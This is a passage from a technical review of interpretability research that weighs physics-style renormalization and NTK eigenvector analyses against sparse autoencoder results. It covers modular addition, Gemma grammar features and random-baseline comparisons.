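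The programme distinguishes implicit from explicit renormalization. Implicit renormalization is coarse-graining that a network carries out during training or while processing an input. The main example is the diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. At high noise only the overall composition is visible, and finer details appear as the noise falls, so the noise level acts as a scale. Explicit renormalization is a procedure that a researcher applies to a finished model to describe it more coarsely, such as keeping only the largest kernel eigenvalues. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of many learned directions, are another example. A small one may find a single "scientist" feature where a larger one finds separate features for Einstein and Turing.

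Greenspan and colleagues want such tools to come with a guarantee. The researcher would pick an observable, such as the probability of a dangerous output, and an error tolerance ε, and changes confined to the discarded components would be guaranteed not to move the observable by more than ε. They call this separation of scales. It would help safety because current tools can show that a description fits well without bounding the effect of what it leaves out.

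On the circle, the five eigenfunctions with at most two waves account for 99.5% of the variance of the random network's preactivations, so a description that keeps only these is very accurate by that measure. But if the labels follow a pattern with four waves, regression with a kernel built from only these five always predicts zero, while regression with the full kernel learns the pattern given enough data. So whether a component is negligible depends on the observable. Greenspan and colleagues list "dangerously irrelevant" features, which shrink under coarse-graining but still affect large-scale behaviour, among the ways a scheme can fail.

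They find three analogies with renormalization in the 2021 book and its results:

- Within one model, cutting off the NTK's small eigenvalues gives a series of coarser and coarser approximations to the learned function.
- Across models, networks with different widths, depths and initial scales can end training in the same basin. One basin contains the networks that behave like regression on fixed features.
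- Across layers, the statistics of preactivations change with depth in a random network. This is the analogy that Roberts and Yaida draw themselves.

They think the layer-to-layer analogy guides the choice of hyperparameters so that gradients neither vanish nor explode, but they do not credit it with finding features. This agrees with the symmetry argument, which leaves K and V as properties of a whole layer. *Renormalization Redux*, a 2025 post, makes a stronger claim, comparing the flow through the layers to curve detectors combining into cat detectors. That comparison describes trained image networks, while the book's layer-to-layer calculation starts from random weights.

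The first analogy comes closest to features because it works with eigenfunctions, and it extends to training. Greenspan and colleagues describe the book's first-order correction as approximately kernel regression with the average of the NTK before and after training. In the two-parameter quadratic model from the section on training, the average kernel predicts 3 − 1.6ε to first order, exactly the result for many small steps. At ε = 0.1 it predicts 2.80, while the true prediction is 2.84, the initial kernel gives 3 and the trained kernel gives 2.68. Finding a trained network's features this way therefore requires that network's kernel, which the random ensemble does not provide.

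### Objections and replies

Roberts and Yaida note that their coarse-graining flow has no inverse, because two different joint distributions can lead to the same distribution once the earlier variables are integrated out. This loss of information is serious for interpretability, because the calculation integrates over all the hidden layers to reach the output distribution, and researchers look for features in those layers.

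Supporters can reply that every explanation leaves something out, and that this does no harm if the missing detail has little effect on the behaviour being explained. This is true of explicit renormalization, where a researcher examines a trained model and decides what to discard, but it does not make the layer-to-layer flow informative about hidden features.

A second objection, about scale, came from a field theorist who commented on *Renormalization Redux* and asked what the regulator is. In physics, a regulator is a device, such as an upper limit on energy, that removes the part of a theory nobody trusts. The commenter wanted the choice justified and suspected that the post confused a regulator with the small parameter of an expansion. The reply was that one layer of the network acts as a coarse-graining step, like grouping magnets on a lattice. It listed the depth-to-width ratio L/n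 and a scale set by the data as possible cutoffs, but acknowledged that nobody yet knows how they fit together. The suspicion seems justified for L/n, which measures how large the corrections are and does not mark a level of detail to ignore.

Physicists can also use distance to decide which interactions matter. In a row of magnets, each one interacts with its neighbours. Neurons in a plain layer have no such natural distance, because each connects to every neuron in the next layer and their order is arbitrary. Kevin Grosvenor and Ro Jefferson obtained a true field theory by treating depth as a continuous distance. Greenspan and colleagues report that this theory covers only plain and recurrent networks at initialization. They suggest other distances, between words in a text or between inputs as measured by a kernel, but concede that finding the right scale is largely an empirical matter.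 Even in physics, a clear distance does not always keep interactions local. Summing over every second magnet in a row leaves interactions only between neighbours, but doing so on a two-dimensional grid also produces interactions between more distant magnets.

The best answer so far comes from work on kernels. Jessica Howard and colleagues, whose work Greenspan and colleagues review, use the data to set the cutoff. Eigenfunctions with eigenvalues far below T/P act like extra noise on the labels, so they can be dropped if T is raised to compensate. For the circle, dropping every eigenfunction with more than two waves means adding about 0.005 to T. This gives a definite scale and rule, but only for a fixed kernel. It also ranks functions by how easily a network learns them, without showing what they mean.

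Another commenter argued that nothing inside a network determines which details matter, and that even its next-word predictions are a poor guide, because a language model may wander off topic and return without harming the final answer. The guarantee that Greenspan and colleagues want is compatible with this view, since the researcher has to supply the observable. Renormalization does not solve the separate problem of choosing an observable for something like deception.

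Universality is also a difficulty, because materials in the same class share critical exponents, so the exponents cannot identify the material. Tanh and sine networks likewise share a class at initialization, whatever data they are later trained on, while interpretability research looks for the differences between a cat classifier and a truck classifier. Greenspan and colleagues do not expect universality to hold in networks generally. They would settle for a weaker property, in which the important features and their ranking change little under small changes in the data, the architecture or the random initialization. That would help interpretability, because a feature that appears in only one training run is a poor basis for general claims. But this is a property of trained networks, and it does not follow from sharing a class at initialization.

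The objection closest to the symmetry argument is that these methods assume the parts of a network are all alike. One commenter asked whether field theory, given measurements of all the chemicals in a tiger at scrambled positions, could tell its tissues apart or only describe its overall thermodynamics. Parts of a trained network can also become specialized, as tissues do. Greenspan and colleagues describe small networks that start with weights very close to zero and learn modular addition (arithmetic on a clock face). Single neurons jump one after another from near zero to large values, and each becomes a recognizable part of the calculation. A theory that averages over interchangeable neurons describes such a network badly.

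The reply to the tiger question drew an analogy to semiconductors. Physicists first work out an effective theory of the regular crystal, then treat the few nearest impurities individually and the distant ones as statistical noise. An account of a neural network could similarly combine a few specific circuits with a statistical theory of everything else. As a first step, the reply proposed that researchers model the error left by a feature-level description as nearly Gaussian noise with its own correlations, in addition to measuring its size. The statistics of random networks could then plausibly serve as a theory of what remains after someone has found the features by other means.

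## Features measured in trained models

Randomly drawn weights have no preferred direction in a layer, so a theory of random networks can describe kernel eigenfunctions but cannot pick out a particular direction. A few groups have begun to measure whether these eigenfunctions correspond to anything a person would name in trained networks.

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) explains that the two meanings of "feature" have remained separate because interpretability definitions generally lack a precise mathematical form, while the definition based on a changing NTK is precise but hard to interpret. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, looks for interpretable features in the NTK.

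### Eigenvectors as candidate features

A feature detector gives each input a number that should be high if the input has some property and low if it does not. For one output of a network, the empirical NTK on N inputs is an N × N matrix, so each of its eigenvectors gives every input a number, as a detector does. An eigenvector ψ can also score an input x outside the original N, through the sum Σ_i ψ(x_i) H(x_i, x), where H is the kernel. Lin conjectures that the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues track features the network has learned.

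In the lazy regime there is some reason to expect this, because training is then kernel regression and a network learns the patterns with the largest eigenvalues first. Lin's networks are outside the lazy regime, and no theorem covers the eigenvectors of their trained kernels. She calls her hypothesis a "theoretically-motivated empirical conjecture", and the only evidence for it is how well the eigenvectors match independently identified features.

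### Modular addition in a perceptron

Lin's first test uses a network whose features are already known. The task is to add two numbers from 0 to 28 modulo 29, so that 25 + 10 gives 6. The network has 58 inputs, two of which are switched on for each pair, and one hidden layer of 512 neurons that square their preactivations. Lin trained it on 70% of the 841 possible pairs. It fitted these perfectly while its accuracy on the remaining pairs was still zero. Between epochs 75 and 100, accuracy on the remaining pairs jumped to 100%, a sudden late rise called grokking.

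Andrey Gromov showed in 2023 how networks of this kind solve the problem. Each hidden preactivation is the sum of a wave in a, such as cos(2πka/29), and a wave in b. Squaring this sum gives a term proportional to the product of the two waves, which is a sum of waves in a + b and a − b. The output layer combines the waves in a + b so that they reinforce each other only at the correct answer. There are 14 frequencies k, each with a sine and a cosine, so each of the four families (a, b, a + b and a − b) contains 28 waves.

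The largest eigenvalues of the trained network's NTK fell into two blocks of 56, each followed by a sharp drop. Lin measured the overlap between a block and a family of waves by summing the squared inner products of their vectors, which gives 28 for a perfect match. The first block scored 27.54 with the waves in a and 0.13 with the waves in a + b, and the second scored 0.27 and 26.53. Lin reports that the first block also contains the waves in b, and that the second also contains the waves in a − b. Random vectors scored about 1.8, close to the 56 × 28/841 = 1.86 expected by chance. The two blocks also appeared, with the expected sizes, when she replaced 29 with 19, 23 or 31.

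The 28 waves in a can be combined into any function of a whose average is zero, because such a function has 29 values and one constraint. A high overlap therefore shows that the eigenvectors depend on a alone or b alone, but not that they are waves. Likewise, the family a + b contains every zero-average function of the correct answer, so part of the second block's match is an alignment of the kernel with the labels, which earlier studies had found in other networks. The match with a − b is more interesting, because a − b is not the answer and enters the calculation only as a by-product of squaring.

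### What the initial kernel already contains

The first block is present before training. Lin traces it to a factor x·x′ in the kernel, which is zero unless two pairs share a number in the same position.

The argument becomes exact after averaging over the random weights. For squaring neurons, the average initial NTK is a constant plus c(x·x′)², where c is a fixed multiple and x·x′ is 2 for identical pairs, 1 for pairs that share one number and 0 otherwise. The 56 functions that depend on a alone or b alone have eigenvalue 31c, and the other 784 non-constant functions have eigenvalue 2c. This average therefore predicts the first block, including its size.

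It does not predict the second block. Waves in a + b are among the 784 functions with equal eigenvalues, and nothing distinguishes them from the rest, because the same initial network could equally be trained to multiply the two numbers.

Lin found that the overlap between the second block and the waves in a + b was small at initialization and rose smoothly until about the end of grokking. It rose fastest near epoch 75, when test accuracy started to improve. She suggests that similar curves could help to monitor when a network acquires a feature, if they also appear in less controlled settings. The finite-width theory allows such an effect in principle, because the NTK's change during training depends on the labels. But the theory treats this change as a small correction, and Lin leaves the analytical explanation of the second block to future work.

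### A transformer that uses only a few frequencies

The second test is sharper because the network uses only some of the waves. Lin trained a one-layer transformer on the same task, with vectors of 64 components, four attention heads and 256 hidden neurons. Neel Nanda and colleagues had found in 2023 that such a transformer relies on a few "key" frequencies that vary with the random seed. In Lin's main run the key frequencies were 1 and 12, so only four waves in each family mattered.

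This transformer has no normalization, and the NTK contributions of its layers differ by orders of magnitude, so Lin computed a separate NTK for each layer's parameters. In three of the four layers, the top five eigenvectors overlapped with the waves in a and b at the key frequencies, scoring 3.86 to 3.90 out of 4. In the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final activations into predictions, the top five overlapped with the waves in a + b, scoring 3.97. Random vectors scored between 0.10 and 0.16. The eigenvectors match particular waves among a much larger set of functions of the same variable.

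The other four seeds gave weaker and more uneven matches, between 38% and 98% of the maximum. Lin calls the pattern robust, which is fair for most layers, but in some runs the second group of eigenvectors in the hidden layer's output matrix mixed several families.

In some layers, gradients also add little information beyond the activations. Lin shows that the unembedding's NTK is the matrix of inner products between the final activations on different inputs. Its eigenvectors are therefore the principal components of those activations, apart from the subtraction of the mean, so PCA on the activations would have found the same waves.

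No statistic of the random ensemble could predict which frequencies a run will use. Since 29 is prime, multiplying all the numbers by the same nonzero factor modulo 29 leaves the task unchanged, and the random initialization treats all number tokens alike. One such relabelling turns a network that uses frequencies 1 and 12 into one that uses 2 and 5. If the training pairs are chosen at random, both networks are equally likely, so every frequency is equally likely to become a key frequency.

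*Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties* (2025) finds a comparable alignment in networks that physicists use to infer how quarks and gluons share a proton's momentum. During training, the NTK eigenvectors with large eigenvalues aligned with the directions that affect the measured quantities. These eigenvectors are features in the theory's sense, but the paper compares them with what the data constrain, not with concepts a person would name.

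### Grammar in a small language model

Lin's third test used Gemma-3-270M, a pretrained language model with 18 blocks and 640-component vectors. She selected 1,024 passages of 64 tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with 128 passages for each of eight parts of speech. Both the actual next word and the model's predicted next word had to belong to that part of speech. A tagging program also labelled the predicted words for properties such as past tense or plural, which gave 14 grammatical features in total.

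Lin estimated that storing every gradient for 1,000 inputs, 100 outputs and 100 million parameters would take 40,000 GB. She instead used the Lanczos method, which finds the top eigenvectors by repeatedly multiplying vectors by the kernel, without storing all the gradients. For each block, she computed the top 25 eigenvectors of the NTK restricted to the matrix that writes the perceptron's output back to the residual stream.

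The score for each feature is the AUROC, the probability that a random passage with the feature ranks above a random passage without it. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Lin chose the best eigenvector on half of the passages and scored it on the other half. For comparison, she did the same with the top 25 principal components of each layer's activations.

| Next word is | Best NTK eigenvector | Best principal component |
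|---|---|---|
| a noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| a verb | 0.968 | 0.934 |
| a determiner ("the", "my") | 0.758 | 0.717 |
| plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |
| in the past tense | 0.957 | 0.951 |

The eigenvectors did better than a simple method on 13 of the 14 features, by 0.03 on average. In three more random draws of the passages, they did better in 36 of 41 comparisons. The advantage is consistent but modest, and it was measured on a small model and very simple text. Part of it may come from the way gradients are computed. They pass through the later layers, so they depend on how the model produces its next word, and the labels describe that same word.

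Lin also lists the passages that score highest on individual eigenvectors. For one eigenvector in layer 16, all of the top 20 passages continue with a verb such as "play" or "sleep", and most of them end in "to". This eigenvector seems to detect infinitives, but a detector for the word "to" would also rank most of these passages highly. Lin did not run the same analysis on a randomly initialized Gemma, whose activations would still depend on the last word of each passage. She also notes that her results are correlational, since she did not change the model along any of these eigenvectors to see whether its behaviour changed.

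### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have made this comparison for their own method. An SAE learns a set of directions and reconstructs each of a model's activations from only a few of them. Each direction belongs to a hidden unit called a latent, and researchers often treat the latents as the model's features.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three kinds of random model:

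- the model at its actual initialization, before any training
- a model with every weight matrix redrawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix
- the same, but with the trained matrices for reading and writing words left in place

In a further control, the trained model received a new random vector for each occurrence of each word, so words no longer had consistent representations.

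Heap and colleagues scored the latents automatically. They had a large language model write an explanation of each latent from passages that activated it, then use the explanation to judge whether the words marked in a passage were the ones that activated the latent. In many settings, the average AUROC for random models was close to that for the trained model, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest models than for the largest. Measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations were also broadly similar for trained and random models.

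The latents themselves differed between trained and untrained models. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one latent responded to the word "papers" and another to "trainers", and such latents are easy to explain. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spread over different words. This spread increased in later layers of trained models but generally stayed low in random models. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different words and still matched a single explanation.

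A random network can preserve sparse structure. Suppose an input is x = Σ_j a_j f_j, where only a few of the coefficients a_j are nonzero. For any matrix W, Wx = Σ_j a_j (W f_j), so the same few coefficients describe the output along new directions. Heap and colleagues also found, in toy experiments, that random two-layer networks can make their inputs look sparser. They do not decide between the two explanations. In both cases, an SAE on a random model finds real structure, but that structure comes from the text and the architecture.

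### Replies

The finding does not hold everywhere. Trenton Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that automated scores clearly separate trained and random one-layer transformers. Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs recover much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest chess differs from text because a useful concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

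According to a comment on the forum post *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Karvonen, Sam Marks and other researchers replied that the results are valid but partly reflect the scoring pipeline used. The commenter adds that it is unsurprising if SAEs learn features of the data instead of features of the model. This account is second-hand, but one of Heap and colleagues' checks supports the point about scoring. SAEs with only twice as many latents as activation components, and only four active at a time, reconstructed the activations much worse but got similar interpretability scores. Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores do not establish that SAEs find more than a random model contains.

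### Random autoencoders on a trained model

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the SAE and left the language model trained. They first built artificial 100-component activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, three of four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (one found 3 of the 3,200), while the fourth, TopK, found 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, TopK found 43% and the others 7 to 9%, mostly the common ones.

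Real activations come with no list of true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. The first kept its latents' directions fixed at random values. The second kept its encoder, the part that decides which latents are active, fixed at random values. The third kept each direction's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or more. The table shows results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds. Probing measures how well one or five latents predict a concept such as a text's language. Editing measures whether changing latents alters one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

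| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they write that the baselines "match" trained SAEs. No single baseline is close on every measure, and their headline comparison uses the best of the three baselines for each measure. Across all their models and layers, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Still, an SAE with random directions comes surprisingly close to a trained one, within 0.03, at predicting concepts from a single latent. With about 74,000 latents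 to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept.

The version kept near its random start is the least convincing baseline because the restriction leaves plenty of room for learning. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its start can also have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction at right angles to the start, while two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a direction restricted in this way has essentially no chance of coinciding with a given feature, but it can still align partly with one. The encoder of this version also trains freely.

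They chose this version because they saw that an ordinary SAE reached most of its final accuracy after 5% of its training, when most of its directions had barely moved. They propose that SAEs train in a lazy regime, making many small adjustments to nearly fixed random directions. This hypothesis is about the SAE used for measurement, not about whether the language model trained lazily.

The editing results for the other models are hard to interpret. In layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and in Llama-3-8B, trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53, and every baseline scored between 0.48 and 0.52. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. One SAE with zero explained variance scored 0.485. The trained SAEs hardly worked for editing in these layers either, so little can be concluded from their similarity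 to the random baselines.

Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests that supplied the probing and editing scores. Chanin advises against using two other SAEBench scores, which measure how selectively an SAE isolates a concept, because they are unreliable. The remaining scores were noisier, and worse for distinguishing between SAEs, than researchers had assumed. Two SAEs with equal scores may therefore differ in quality. Korznikov and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and describe their paper as a criticism of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

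### What a random baseline can rule out

If a random network gets the same score as a trained one, the score is not evidence of what training added. This is the strongest conclusion that Heap and colleagues' experiment supports, and it applies to any method that looks for features. For example, Lin's comparison with principal components shows that the NTK adds something to a simpler analysis of the same trained model, but not that the features came from training.

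A trained network and a random one can have the same average score but represent different things. For example, half of a trained model's latents might respond to single words and score 0.9, while the other half track abstract properties and score 0.8, for an average of 0.85. A random model could have the same average even if all its latents respond to single words.

A trained network may use a feature that is also present in a random network. In Lin's perceptron, for example, the first block consists of functions of a alone and b alone. These functions lead the kernel's spectrum at initialization, and the trained network builds its solution from them. Discarding every feature that also appears in an untrained network would therefore discard the first step of the algorithm. To find out whether a network uses a feature, one has to intervene on it and see whether the output changes.

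The comparison also depends on which random network is used. Heap and colleagues' redrawn models resembled the trained ones more closely than the models at initialization did, perhaps because redrawing kept the size of the trained weights. Only the models at initialization correspond to the ensemble that the effective theory describes. A baseline with trained word vectors, or with random directions drawn to match the covariance of real activations (as in the table's third row), contains information from training.

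### Do width, L/n or the activation function predict features?

None of the experiments described here tests whether the theory's parameters predict which features form. Lin varied the modulus, the random seed and the choice of passages, but never the width, the depth or the activation function. Greenspan and colleagues treat width and initialization variance as "control parameters that select broad regimes", such as lazy training or feature learning, but report no experiment linking either parameter to a particular feature.

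Heap and colleagues' range of model sizes comes closest, but it cannot isolate the effect of L/n. The smallest Pythia model has 6 layers and a width of 512, for an L/n of about 0.012, and the largest has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, for an L/n of about 0.008. The number of latents in each SAE also grew with the width, and Heap and colleagues suspect that larger SAEs get better scores because their latents are more specific. Wide networks develop similar kernels at different widths, which suggests that features may not depend much on width once it is large enough, but the comparison of kernels did not identify any features.

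The average initial kernel of a plain perceptron with Gaussian weights depends only on the inputs' lengths and their inner product. In modular addition, all inputs have the same length, so the average kernel has the same three groups of eigenfunctions for any activation function, width or depth: the constant, the 56 functions of a alone or b alone, and the 784 others. The parameters C_b, C_W and L/n, and the universality class, change only the three eigenvalues. Before training, the average kernel therefore gives waves in a + b the same eigenvalue as every other function in the third group.

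In a single network of finite width, random fluctuations break the tie among the 784 functions differently for each initial draw, and L/n sets the size of these fluctuations. One could train many copies of the small transformer at several widths, record each copy's key frequencies, and check whether its own kernel favoured those frequencies at initialization, but nobody in this literature reports this experiment. If the kernels did favour them, the theory would predict how strongly the initial draw biases the choice, though one would still have to examine the individual network to identify its frequencies.
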